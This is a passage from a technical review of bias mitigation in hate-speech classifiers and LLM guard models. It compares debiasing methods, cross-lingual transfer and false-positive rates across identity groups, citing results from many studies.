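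A team that can retrain the classifier might also start from a mitigated model. Doing so reduced the template gap from 4.20 to 3.36 on Gab but raised it from 3.80 to 4.53 on Stormfront, so there is no good case for always starting from one.

### Debiasing the language model first

An organisation might try to remove bias from the underlying language model before training it to detect abuse. Steed, Panda and colleagues (*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, 2022) tested whether bias in RoBERTa passes into a toxicity classifier trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. They added random noise to the model's word representations, or replaced all its weights with random ones, and then trained it as usual.

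Both changes greatly altered the language model's associations with identity terms, but the classifier's bias fell only modestly for the typical term. For the worst-affected terms, such as "gay", bias did not fall and may have risen. The version with random weights reached only 67% accuracy, so its errors are weak evidence about a useful classifier. One of the noisy versions is better evidence because its accuracy was 93%, compared with 94% for the original.

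Across all the versions, the classifier's bias against a term depended more on how often the term appeared in toxic training comments than on the language model's negativity toward it. A 10% rise in the share of toxic mentions was associated with a 6.3% higher false positive rate, while a typical difference in the language model's negativity was associated with a 3.7% higher rate. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated the experiment with BERT in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* and reached largely the same conclusion.

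Pretraining can still matter. Baksi and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term from the toxicity training data, but the classifier remained biased unless they also removed the pretraining. They suspect that BERT had already learned from the web that "gay" often appears in insults. Ramponi and Tonelli also hid such words during training, but they masked the words and kept the rest of each post. This halved false positives, so keeping the rest of the post may matter.

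Steed and colleagues see no conflict between their results and those of Jin and colleagues, which they read as further evidence that fine-tuning can partly overwrite a language model's biases. Jin and colleagues applied their mitigation while training the model on a related task, rather than by editing a general language model.

More recent work suggests that mitigation during pretraining may still help. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that deleting the toxic sentences, 3.39% of a small pretraining corpus, significantly lowered the resulting model's bias. Deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences did not lower it as much. The paper measured bias in the language model itself, so whether a classifier built on such a model would flag fewer harmless posts remains to be tested. Results may also differ for models adapted by prompting, since *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between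 Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* contrasts its findings with those for fine-tuning.

### The answer depends on the measuring dataset

Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, argue that earlier studies missed a link between a language model's bias and the bias of a classifier built on it because they measured bias on unbalanced data. They trained ALBERT, BERT and RoBERTa on Jigsaw comments with known target groups, then tested each classifier on ordinary held-out comments and on a balanced set. They made the balanced set by adding copies of comments with the other groups' names swapped in, so that every group had the same contexts and the same share of toxic examples.

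A single classifier's scores could differ greatly between the two test sets. RoBERTa's gap in false-negative rate between racial groups was 12.7 points on the ordinary comments and 1.1 on the balanced set, but its gap between religious groups rose from 3.0 to 16.0 points. Of 27 gaps in error rates or AUC, 19 were smaller on the balanced set and 8 were larger, although no model had changed. This fits Wang and Song's finding that false-positive gaps between groups often reflect the kinds of sentences in a test.

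One measure of language-model bias rose consistently with the classifiers' unfairness on the balanced set but had no consistent relationship with it on the ordinary comments. A second measure correlated negatively with unfairness, and a third gave mixed results. These correlations cover only three models, so they can't settle the dispute with Steed and colleagues.

Elsafoury and colleagues also tried to remove the bias directly with SentDebias. This method finds directions v₁, v₂ and so on along which a language model's representations of different groups differ, then subtracts them from each representation h:

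new h = h − Σ over j of (h · vⱼ) vⱼ

They did this before training the classifiers and concluded that it mostly failed to improve fairness. The results in their table are more mixed. Across the nine combinations of model and attribute, the AUC gap shrank in at least six, but the FPR gap grew in at least five. A forum worried about false positives could reasonably agree with their conclusion.

Applying SentDebias after the toxicity training shrank most of the fairness gaps but reduced AUC to about 0.5, which is chance level. The gaps shrank mainly because the classifiers could no longer separate toxic from non-toxic text.

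Counterfactual data augmentation by identity swapping worked best. The trainer adds copies of comments with the group's name replaced by another group's and keeps the original label, unlike in the label-flipping edits that Sen and colleagues studied. For RoBERTa, this cut the FNR gap for religion from 16.0 to 0.3 points and raised AUC from 0.851 to 0.873, but the FPR gap for race grew from 0.3 to 1.8 points.

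Elsafoury (2023), in *Thesis Distillation*, acknowledges that identity swapping may have performed best because the test set also used swapped comments. The method is also hard to apply to comments that identify someone's background only through a personal name.

### Refitting the same methods on two datasets

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, refitted six mitigations on Civil Comments and on a Jigsaw dataset. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, each in one version per type of bias and one version for race, gender and religion together. Their measure of individual unfairness is the change in a model's predicted probability after an identity swap:

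unfairness(x) = |p(x) − average over other groups g′ of p(x with g′ named instead)|

They average this over the test comments. For each method, the table gives the number of model set-ups, out of four, in which that average fell, listed in the order race, gender, religion.

| Method | What it does | Civil Comments | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group balance | Trains on equal numbers of comments about each group | 0, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 4 |
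| Group-class balance | Balances toxic and harmless comments across groups too | 0, 3, 4 | 3, 2, 4 |
| Identity swapping | Adds copies that name another group | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Dropout | Switches off random parts of the network during training | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Attention entropy | Makes the model spread its attention over more words | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 4 |
| Causal debiasing | Favours patterns that hold whichever group a text names | 2, 4, 1 | 1, 0, 4 |

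Causal debiasing gave different results on Civil Comments and Jigsaw, so testing it on only one of them could have been misleading. It helped with gender in every set-up on Civil Comments and in none on Jigsaw. For religion, it helped in one set-up on Civil Comments and in all four on Jigsaw.

The gender reversal may be mostly noise, since no change exceeded 0.22 percentage points. The religion changes were larger, up to 0.83 points. A change of platform can't explain the reversal, because the comments in both datasets come from Civil Comments. A method this sensitive to the choice of sample is unlikely to work well on a forum with quite different posts.

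Identity swapping reduced unfairness in all 24 cases, often by a wide margin. For BERT and race on Civil Comments, unfairness fell from 3.17 to 0.50 points. But swapping trains a model to do almost exactly what this measure tests. On unaltered comments, the FPR gap between comments about black people and comments about white people grew in all eight race comparisons, for example from 0.50 to 5.88 points for BERT on Civil Comments. This may be because the identity words had offset other differences between the two sets of comments until the model learned to ignore those words.

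*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) found that, in tests on stereotypes in language models, training on swapped text worked well on some datasets and categories but generalised poorly to others.

Wang and colleagues also tested three language models that classify comments from a prompt, without retraining. Instructing the models not to rely on stereotypes or biases about the attribute in question lowered individual unfairness in all 18 combinations of model, attribute and dataset, but did not always narrow the gaps in error rates between groups. Telling the models to imagine a world without such bias sometimes raised individual unfairness.

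### Choosing among refitted models

Wang and colleagues then retrained the classifier with explanation regularisation, choosing the penalty's weight, α, by a combination of accuracy and fairness on validation comments. This lowered several kinds of bias on both datasets with little loss of accuracy, and narrowed the gap in false negative rates most consistently. Wang and colleagues think earlier work was less successful because it chose α by accuracy alone. Combining the penalty with identity swapping reduced individual unfairness more than either did alone.

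The word list needn't be complete. Penalising only pronouns such as "he" and "her" worked almost as well as penalising the full list, even when gender bias was measured with 222 words for each gender. This is encouraging for teams adapting a list to a new platform, but a partial list may work less well for religious or ethnic groups, because most of their names are far less common than pronouns.

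Choosing the fairest of several refitted models is harder. Ranking the models by how much they relied on identity words predicted their order on individual unfairness less accurately than measuring that unfairness directly on a few hundred validation comments. Neither approach predicted the test-set ranking on gaps in group error rates better than chance, even though the validation and test comments came from the same dataset. A team that refits several methods and keeps the one with the smallest gap in false positive rates on a few hundred comments may therefore be choosing largely at random. It needs a larger validation set to choose a method and a separate test set to measure how much that method improves fairness.

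## Checking target groups and languages absent from training

Most of the mitigations covered so far need a list of words or groups. Masking and explanation regularisation need a list of words, and identity swapping needs words that can replace one another. Reweighting and Group DRO need a label for the group each training post mentions. Developers usually draw up these lists from the groups in their own corpus, so the lists may omit a group that users argue about on a forum that installs the classifier later.

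Suppose the developers masked "Muslim" and "Jewish" but not "Sikh". If hardly any training posts mention Sikhs, the classifier has had little chance to learn to link the word with abuse, and it may not flag harmless posts about them. But if pretraining on web text already tied the word to insults, the mitigation has done nothing to weaken that link, and the classifier may wrongly flag those posts. Results for Muslims and Jews can't show which has happened. A new slur tends to cause the opposite error. The classifier may miss it because no training post labelled as hate contained the word.

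### Generating a filter from a group's name

Chen, Risius and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness*, designed a method called GetFair for groups absent from training. It puts a filter, a small neural network, between the encoder and the output layer. The filter is supposed to remove whatever reveals which group a post is about. Training a separate filter for each group would again require a fixed list, so GetFair trains a "hypernetwork", a network that produces the weights of other networks:

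1. Take pretrained word vectors for the words that name the group and average them.
2. Feed the average to the hypernetwork, which outputs the weights of that group's filter.
3. If a post mentions several groups, average the weights of their filters.
4. Pass the encoder's representation of the post through the filter and classify the result.

The filter, encoder and output layer are trained to minimise

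L(abuse) + γ × L(imitation) + μ × L(alignment) − λ × L(group)

L(group) is the loss of an adversary that tries to guess the group from the filtered representation. The imitation term protects accuracy by encouraging the classifier to give a post similar scores with and without the filter. The alignment term is the one meant to help with new groups. For each pair of training groups g and h, it adds

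[similarity of the word vectors of g and h − similarity of the filters of g and h]²

If the vectors for "Sikh" and "Muslim" are close, the hypernetwork should produce similar filters for both, even if no training post mentioned Sikhs.

GetFair still cannot choose a filter until the groups a post is about have been identified. Human annotators identified them in the experiments, but a live system would need a word list or another classifier. A slur coined after the word vectors were trained would have no vector.

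### Results for groups held out of training

Chen and colleagues removed every post about two groups from the training data, then tested on posts that mention at least one of them. They did this twice on a Jigsaw dataset and twice on Measuring Hate Speech, a corpus of posts from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The table shows one test on each dataset. The held-out groups were Muslims and white people in Jigsaw, and religion and sexuality in Measuring Hate Speech. The gaps are the average absolute differences between a group's error rate and the overall rate, in percentage points.

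| Method | Jigsaw: accuracy | FPR gap | FNR gap | Measuring Hate Speech: accuracy | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GetFair | 73.7% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 71.1% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Learned trigger added to each post | 68.9% | 1.8 | 5.6 | 64.7% | 4.0 | 9.8 |
| Masking of misleading words | 63.9% | 13.0 | 13.5 | 70.5% | 17.3 | 23.3 |
| Feature-effect augmentation | 62.4% | 0.3 | 3.6 | 59.2% | 2.0 | 5.3 |
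| Token-level disambiguation | 59.5% | 0.7 | 5.4 | 63.2% | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Biased committee | 50.7% | 1.4 | 2.1 | 50.5% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

GetFair had the highest accuracy in all four tests, though by only 0.1 points in one of them. Masking, which halved false positives in Ramponi and Tonelli's experiments, had the largest gaps in all four.

The biased committee, an ensemble that gives more weight to training posts that contradict a bias, had the smallest combined gap on Measuring Hate Speech. Half of the test posts were hateful, so its accuracy of 50.5% is about what guessing would achieve. Its F1 of 0.669 implies that it flagged almost every post, including about 99% of the harmless ones, which is why its gap between groups was so small.

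Feature-effect augmentation had the opposite fault. It matched GetFair's FPR gap on Jigsaw, but its accuracy and F1 imply that it missed about 73% of the hateful posts and flagged only 3% of the harmless ones. By the same calculation, GetFair missed about 30% of the hateful posts and flagged 23% of the harmless ones.

The published AUC values don't reliably show how the methods differ. For most of the baselines in the second Jigsaw test, AUC is almost identical to accuracy. This would happen on a balanced test set if the AUC came from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores, which would put those baselines at a disadvantage.

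More seriously, the gaps don't show whether new groups fare worse than familiar ones. Every test post mentions a held-out group, so the overall rate comes entirely from such posts. A classifier that flagged 40% of harmless posts about Muslims and the same share of those about white people could have a gap near zero, even if it flagged just 10% of harmless posts that mention only Christians. Chen and colleagues also report no results for an unmitigated model, so we can't tell how much mitigation helped. The best evidence for GetFair's design is that removing its alignment term raised the combined gap on Jigsaw from 0.4 to 4.3 points, with almost the same F1.

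Even a well-designed test of this kind is easier than a new corpus. The held-out posts come from the same platforms and period as the training posts, and annotators labelled them under the same instructions. A useful first step is to train the model with and without the mitigation, once with the group's posts included and once with them removed, and compare the gains:

share kept = gain with the group held out / gain with the group included

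If mitigation lowers the false positive rate on harmless posts about Muslims by 15 percentage points (from 30% to 15%) when training includes such posts, and by 6 points (from 26% to 20%) when it doesn't, then 6/15, or 40%, of the reduction remains when the group is absent from training. Repeating the calculation on a second corpus shows how much more of the reduction is lost when the platform and annotators also change.

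### Biases that a developer tackles one after another

A platform may also discover its classifier's biases gradually and have to fix each one without undoing earlier fixes. *HateDebias* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with the English part of the corpus from *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech* (Huang, Xing and colleagues, 2020). The corpus records each author's age, gender, ethnicity and country, most of which software guessed from profile pictures. The bias here concerns who wrote a tweet, not which group it mentions.

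Lin and colleagues split 23,276 training tweets into four equal parts and revealed one attribute in each. They trained a model to reduce age bias on one part, for example, then gender bias on the next. They tried all 24 orders and measured the FPR gap for all four attributes at the end of each. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

| Debiasing method | All attributes at once | One after another | One after another, with continual learning |
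|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.58 | 6.17 | – |
| Perturbing the input, many small steps | 4.37 | 5.90 | 5.94 |
| Perturbing the input, one step | 4.78 | 6.10 | 5.67 |
| Adversarial training | 5.95 | 6.84 | 4.88 |
| Contrastive learning | 5.81 | 6.12 | 4.36 |

Contrastive learning trains the model to represent tweets with the same label similarly, regardless of the author's attribute. Debiasing one attribute after another did very little by itself, and adversarial training widened the average gap.

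Continual learning methods help a model learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The version in the last column replays earlier tweets that the model found difficult and penalises large changes to its internal representations. It clearly helped adversarial training and contrastive learning, but their macro-F1 fell by 4.7 and 3.1 points respectively. The other two methods gained little or nothing.

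The simulation is milder than what a platform faces because no new group, topic or slur appears. The four parts have the same mix of labels and authors, so only the attribute the developer can see changes from one stage to the next.

### What gets lost between languages

A word list can fail in a new language even when the target groups stay the same. In German, a Jewish man is "der Jude" as the subject of a sentence and "den Juden" as its direct object, so masking only the dictionary form would miss many mentions. *Multilingual HateCheck* needed templates that distinguish gender, number and case to handle such variation.

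Grammatical gender complicates identity swapping. *Bias Beyond English* (Zhou and Lu, 2025) points out that the Russian for "he spoke" and "she spoke" differs in the verb as well as the pronoun, while one Indonesian pronoun covers both "he" and "she". Swapping only the pronoun in Russian produces ungrammatical text and leaves the gender visible in the verb. The paper also suggests that Russian grammar strengthens gender bias in language models, but its results are mixed. Gemma 3's gender-bias score was 40.9 in Russian and 19.0 in English, but it was also high in Thai (33.3), which has no grammatical gender. Another model scored lower in Russian than in English.

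Target groups also differ between languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* covers seven in each language, chosen to suit the local context. Its Hindi groups include lower-caste people, whom a translated American list would probably omit. Slurs and idioms rarely have exact translations, so native speakers adapted the English test cases instead of translating them literally.

Labels can also differ between countries that share a language. *When Does Hate Transfer?* cites research in which annotators from different countries disagreed about posts in the same language.

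### Detection across 14 languages

*When Does Hate Transfer?* is the largest of these tests but measures only detection. It trained Llama 3 8B separately on 14 languages and tested each model on all of them, giving 196 combinations. It used about 9,000 training posts per language where enough were available, half of them hateful, and averaged the results over five runs.

A model usually scored highest on the language it was trained on, with macro-F1 between 75 and 96. The English-trained model scored 78 on French, 74 on Spanish and 69 on German, compared with 94, 90 and 90 for models trained on those languages. Some language pairs transferred much better. The Urdu-trained model scored 85 on Hindi, matching the Hindi model, and the Indonesian-trained model scored 79 on Persian, one point below the Persian model. The Chinese-trained model scored only 38 on Arabic.

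Similarity between languages predicted transfer best, with a rank correlation of 0.46, followed by overlap in the years when the posts were written (0.35). Those correlations leave most of the variation unexplained. Training on all 14 languages together raised the Spanish score by 5 points but lowered Persian and Malay by 16. Training on groups of languages that transferred well to one another never lowered a score and raised some by 5 or 6 points, although the researchers used the same test results to choose the groups.

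Detection transferred better for explicit insults than for hate that relies on local knowledge. The Spanish-trained model caught openly misogynistic posts in Chinese but struggled with one that used an emperor's downfall to belittle women. If writers attack one group mostly with slurs and another mostly through historical allusions, a transferred classifier will detect abuse of the first group more reliably. The study can't show whether this happens, because its main results don't include error rates by group.

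### False positives in ten languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* does allow comparisons between groups. It trained XLM-T, a multilingual model, on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets and tested it on the suite's ten languages. The table shows some of the results, converted from accuracy to error rates.

| Language | In training? | Neutral mentions flagged | Positive statements flagged | Hate with slurs missed |
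|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Yes | 16% | 19% | 48% |
| Portuguese | Yes | 43% | 33% | 23% |
| Polish | No | 11% | 26% | 49% |
| Mandarin | No | 20% | 24% | 29% |
| French | No | 33% | 44% | 26% |
| Hindi | No | 51% | 60% | 36% |
| Arabic | No | 56% | 52% | 23% |

The test cases differ between languages, so small differences in results mean little. Still, the model flagged more than half of the neutral mentions in Hindi and Arabic. Training data in a language did not guarantee fewer false flags, since the model flagged neutral mentions more often in Portuguese, which it was trained on, than in Polish or Mandarin, which were absent from training. In Polish, the model flagged few neutral mentions but also missed many slurs.

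The group the model handled worst also varied by language. On templates that were identical apart from the group, macro-F1 was lowest for gay people in French (56.4, against 70.9 for women), for disabled people in Italian and for black people in Mandarin. A developer who used results in one language to choose which groups to protect could therefore miss the worst problem in another. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a Hindi test suite, likewise found biases tied to particular target communities, and all the models it tested did very poorly on its multilingual cases.

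Neither suite's paper tests a mitigation. The results show that bias differs between languages, but not whether a mitigation developed in one language works in another.

### Direct evidence on mitigation across languages

The direct evidence is very thin. The two closest experiments both leave out something essential.

*Model and Evaluation* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) used all five languages of Huang and colleagues' corpus. It trained one multilingual BERT model with contrastive learning, which brought together tweets with the same label from different languages and from authors with different attributes. For age bias, the FPR gaps in percentage points were as follows.

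| Test tweets | Without mitigation | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.8 | 9.6 |
| Italian | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Spanish | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Polish | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Portuguese | 17.9 | 11.2 |
| Average of the five | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| All tweets pooled | 3.1 | 1.6 |

The pooled gap between older and younger authors halved even though the gap grew in English, which supplies 78% of the corpus. This can happen when the classifier flags older authors more in one language and younger authors more in another, so the differences cancel. Anyone testing a multilingual classifier should therefore report each language separately.

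Some of these figures come from little data. The published accuracies are consistent with a Portuguese test set of 285 tweets, and the Polish corpus comes from 86 users. SentDebias, which Elsafoury and colleagues also tested, had a lower average gap of 3.6 points, but its average AUC was 0.52, barely above chance. Lin, He and colleagues rightly call this "false fairness". The experiment's main limitation is that all five languages were in the training data, so it tests one method in several languages but doesn't test transfer to a new one.

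*Personalisation or Prejudice?* (Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar, 2026) tested countries absent from training in a study of chatbots that remember where a user lives. Llama 3.1 8B missed 32% of hateful posts when asked to classify posts, and 71% overall when told to adopt the identity of someone from a particular country.

Their mitigation, debias tuning, trains the model on each post with and without the country. The loss is

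average of the two classification losses × (1 + α)

where α is above zero if the model answers correctly without the country but wrongly with it, or gives an invalid answer. Otherwise α is zero. They trained with Afghanistan, Brunei, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, then tested on those four and eight other chosen countries.

The fix carried over unevenly to countries absent from training. The share of hateful posts missed fell from 67% to 33% for Afghanistan, which was in the training set, and from 92% to 36% for North Korea, which wasn't. For Cuba, Nicaragua and Russia, also absent from training, the model still missed 66% to 68%. The paper gives conflicting starting rates for these three countries, but even the lower ones range from 76% to 80%. After tuning, results still differed from those for the United Kingdom at p < 0.001 for six of the eight new countries and for none of the four in training.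 The British figure comes from only 50 hateful posts.

Piot and colleagues also translated the posts into each country's language. With posts in Arabic and a Saudi identity, tuning on English posts alone cut the share of posts the model missed from 81% to 28%, and tuning on translated posts cut it to 24%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require Arabic training posts. For Cuba, the model tuned on English still missed 63% of posts in Spanish. Piot and colleagues attribute this to the lack of Spanish training data, but the model also missed 66% in English, so the country seems to matter more than the language.

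The researchers don't report results for a model trained on the same 19,306 posts without the penalty. Ordinary training could have produced part of the improvement, since the tuned model also became better at classifying posts without a country. The researchers also read a sample of the posts labeled hateful that the tuned models had missed, and they doubted the label in 74% of cases, including "I hate racist people very much." Translated English posts also lack the slurs and targets that make posts from a new country difficult to classify. The bias studied comes from the user's supposed country, so the results provide little evidence about false positives on posts that mention minorities.

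### Indirect evidence from language models

Research on models that write text is more encouraging but only indirect evidence about classifiers. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, found that training chatbots on English data to produce less stereotyped or less toxic text also helped in other languages. For most of the models, toxicity fell more in languages that are more common on the web, a rough measure of how much of each language a model saw in pretraining.

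The mitigation that produced this benefit often also weakened the models' command of those languages. In one example, Llama 3.1 stopped giving a toxic continuation to a German prompt but also stopped writing in German. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore recommend mitigating bias in the language where people will use the model, particularly if that language is rare in pretraining data.

Zhou and Lu report that three methods applied with English data also reduced stereotype scores in other languages, including Thai and Indonesian. Interpreting these scores requires checking whether the model understands the language. Qwen 2.5 looks fairer in Thai, where it scored 13.0, than in Chinese, where it scored 26.4, but Zhou and Lu attribute the low Thai score to the model's poor comprehension of Thai. A classifier could likewise show small gaps between groups in a language it handles poorly.

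### Testing a fix in a new language

A team that wants to use a bias-mitigated English classifier in Hindi can test whether the mitigation holds by running the mitigated and unmitigated models, both trained without Hindi posts, on the Hindi part of *Multilingual HateCheck*. It can then compare their FPR and FNR for each group. Judging from the published percentages, the suite probably has about 140 neutral mentions per language, or 20 per group, so one changed decision moves a group's FPR on these mentions by 5 percentage points. The templates make it easy to add cases, and Hindi speakers can supply groups, inflected forms and spellings that the suite lacks.

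The next step is to run both models on real Hindi posts labelled by people from the country where the classifier will be used. If the budget allows, the team should also train two models on Hindi posts, one with the mitigation and one without. Suppose the English fix lowers the FPR on harmless Hindi posts about Muslims from 50% to 44%, while the same method applied in Hindi lowers it from 35% to 20%. In that case, the method works in Hindi, but most of its benefit requires Hindi training data.

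## Large language models used as moderators

A forum that needed an abusive-language classifier in 2020 would probably have downloaded a model trained on one or two labelled corpora, or sent its comments to Perspective. Today it can describe its rules to a general-purpose language model and ask whether a post breaks them. It can also use a guard model, which is a language model trained further to flag unsafe text. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta built the first Llama Guard from Llama 2, while WildGuard and MD-Judge started from Mistral 7B. These guards mainly screen chatbot conversations, so a forum that runs one on comments is using it on a new kind of text.

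*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes systems in which moderators change the policy by editing the prompt. Refitting a bias mitigation may then take one extra sentence in the prompt, and its effect is easy to measure by running the same model with and without that sentence. The effect is usually harder to measure in a finished guard model, because outsiders rarely have a version without the developer's own bias fixes.

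### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February and offers no help with migration. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, have recommended its language-model plugin to Perspective users as a more flexible and cheaper replacement.

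Without Perspective, researchers lose a shared measuring tool. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers tested the system itself in 83 of them and used it in another 140 to measure online discussion, filter training text or grade language models. Nobody will be able to rerun the measurements in those 140 papers.

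Scores from Jigsaw's toxicity model were never very stable, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Anyone who scored an unmitigated model's output one year and a mitigated model's output the next could have mistaken such an update for a mitigation gain.

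Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. An evaluator can still compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but can't get Perspective scores for new posts or for old posts with the identity terms swapped. The scores are also a poor substitute for human labels. Researchers used Perspective both to label training data and to evaluate the resulting models, so a model that had learned to over-flag African American English could be rated highly for doing so.

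The obvious replacements have some of the same faults. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model name people usually use refers to whichever version is newest. Open guard models can usefully take a definition of abuse from the prompt, but people seldom record prompt versions. An evaluator should therefore save the model version, full prompt, threshold and date with every score.

### When nobody knows what the model was trained on

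For most large language models, only the developer can check whether a dataset was unseen in training. Many abuse corpora are freely available online, so an outsider can usually say only that there is no known overlap.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) notes that the training data for the guard models WildGuard and Aegis overlaps the benchmarks of the same names. A good score on a public benchmark may therefore partly reflect memorization, but a bad score is still informative. The four models in Wang and Song's identity-controlled audit could all have been trained on *HateCheck*, yet two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups.

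The safest test uses posts written after the model's training ended. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) tested four commercial moderation services on 1,147 new comments collected from political communities on Reddit. If the provider replaces the model in June, though, posts collected in January may be in the new model's training data.

A private test set stays unseen longer than a public one if its owner never publishes the texts or labels. Running the model on the owner's computers is safer than sending the texts to the provider. However, other researchers can't check results from a private test set.

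Rewriting public test items takes fewer resources, but the results are harder to interpret. After GPT-3.5 paraphrased the Reddit comments, OpenAI's service flagged only 35% of those it had flagged before. Memorised labels are an unlikely cause, since the comments were new. Achara and Chhabra checked paraphrases by hand and found that 16 of 100 harmful Reddit comments and 19 of 200 from Jigsaw data had become harmless. The service was probably also sensitive to the wording.

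To test for memorisation, an evaluator can paraphrase old benchmark items and new posts in the same way. The paraphrases need new labels. If paraphrasing lowers accuracy much more on the old items than on the new posts, the model may have memorised the old items.

### Fewer false alarms, fewer flags

Hu put seven public safety benchmarks into one format, with about 200 items from each, half harmful and half harmless. The benchmarks cover requests to chatbots, chatbots' answers, offensive dialogue, immoral acts and statements about minority groups. The table compares six general-purpose models with four guard models on the same items. It leaves out the benchmark of immoral acts because guard models aren't meant to judge those. The last column is calculated from the other two.

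| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | All items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 57% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 51% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 51% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 35% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 27% |

WildGuard had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model. Training overlap can't explain its low miss rate, because even if it had missed nothing on its own benchmark, its miss rate on the other five would be only about 13%. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma had the fewest false alarms, but they also flagged far less.

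ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it lets through many items that a benchmark with a broader definition counts as harmful. A forum whose rules match that policy might see fewer misses. But a model can also have a low false-alarm rate without any special training. OLMo 2 7B, a general-purpose model, flagged about 11% of the harmless items and missed half of the harmful ones.

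A classifier can appear fairer simply because it flags fewer posts. Suppose it flags 30% of harmless posts about Muslims and 10% of those about Christians, and catches 90% of the abuse against each group. If the site ignores four out of five flags at random, the false positive rates fall to 6% and 2%. The gap between the groups shrinks from 20 percentage points to 4, but harmless posts about Muslims are still three times as likely to be flagged. The site also now misses 82% of the abuse, up from 10%. Studies claiming that a guard model is fairer should therefore compare false positive rates at equal miss rates, or at least report both error rates for each group.

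Hu gives no results by group or dialect. The nearest evidence comes from ToxiGen, the benchmark of statements about minority groups. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 94% of the harmless statements and missed 1% of the harmful ones, while OLMo 2 flagged 1% and missed 72%. These models are small and no longer new, but the contrast shows how little one can learn from an overall score about the kind of error a model makes.

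### How guards treat text about particular identities

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three guards on English sentences from the web, along with four of the filters that developers use to remove unwanted text from a language model's training data. The guards often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, but Llama Guard 3's agreement was only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard.

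Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged partly different kinds of content. Among sentences that no filter had flagged, more than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, while three quarters of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and how people are represented. Tests for bias in hate-speech detection should therefore count only flags in the relevant categories.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) relays a warning that one dominant model could set moderation norms worldwide. The low agreement suggests this hasn't happened yet, but the guards differed in the same direction on some identities. The table shows the share of sentences each system flagged.

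| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These rates are so high because every sentence in the table had already triggered at least one filter. The guards flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. The selection also makes the groups hard to compare. The blocklist flagged more of the sentences about transgender people and women, so these probably contained more sexual vocabulary, and a guard may have flagged them for that vocabulary rather than for the identity mentioned.

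The same problem affects the most extreme result. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mention Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions, but the blocklist flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans. Many of these sentences may come from the same sort of web page, such as sex adverts. Changing only the identity in each sentence would help show whether the identity or the rest of the sentence causes the flagging. The pattern also has exceptions. Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged sentences about non-binary people less often than those about men.

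Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that the guards flagged. This is not a false positive rate, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and they asked the students whether to remove each text rather than whether it was abusive.

### One model, two corpora, two patterns of bias

Bias can also concern whose judgement a model follows. Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure?*, tested eight hate-speech classifiers and three general-purpose language models on two corpora that record each annotator's gender and ethnicity. They began with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from a label:

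b(text, label) = average over possible labels y of [o(y) − p(y)]²

Here p(y) is the model's probability for y, and o(y) is 1 for the label in question and 0 for the others. Suppose a model gives a post an 80% chance of being hateful. The score is 0.04 if the label is "hateful" and 0.64 if it is "harmless". If most annotators chose "hateful" and one chose "harmless", the difference between that annotator's score and the majority's is 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60.

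They then counted how often this difference was negative, zero or positive, first for all annotators (P) and then for one group (Q), and compared the two distributions:

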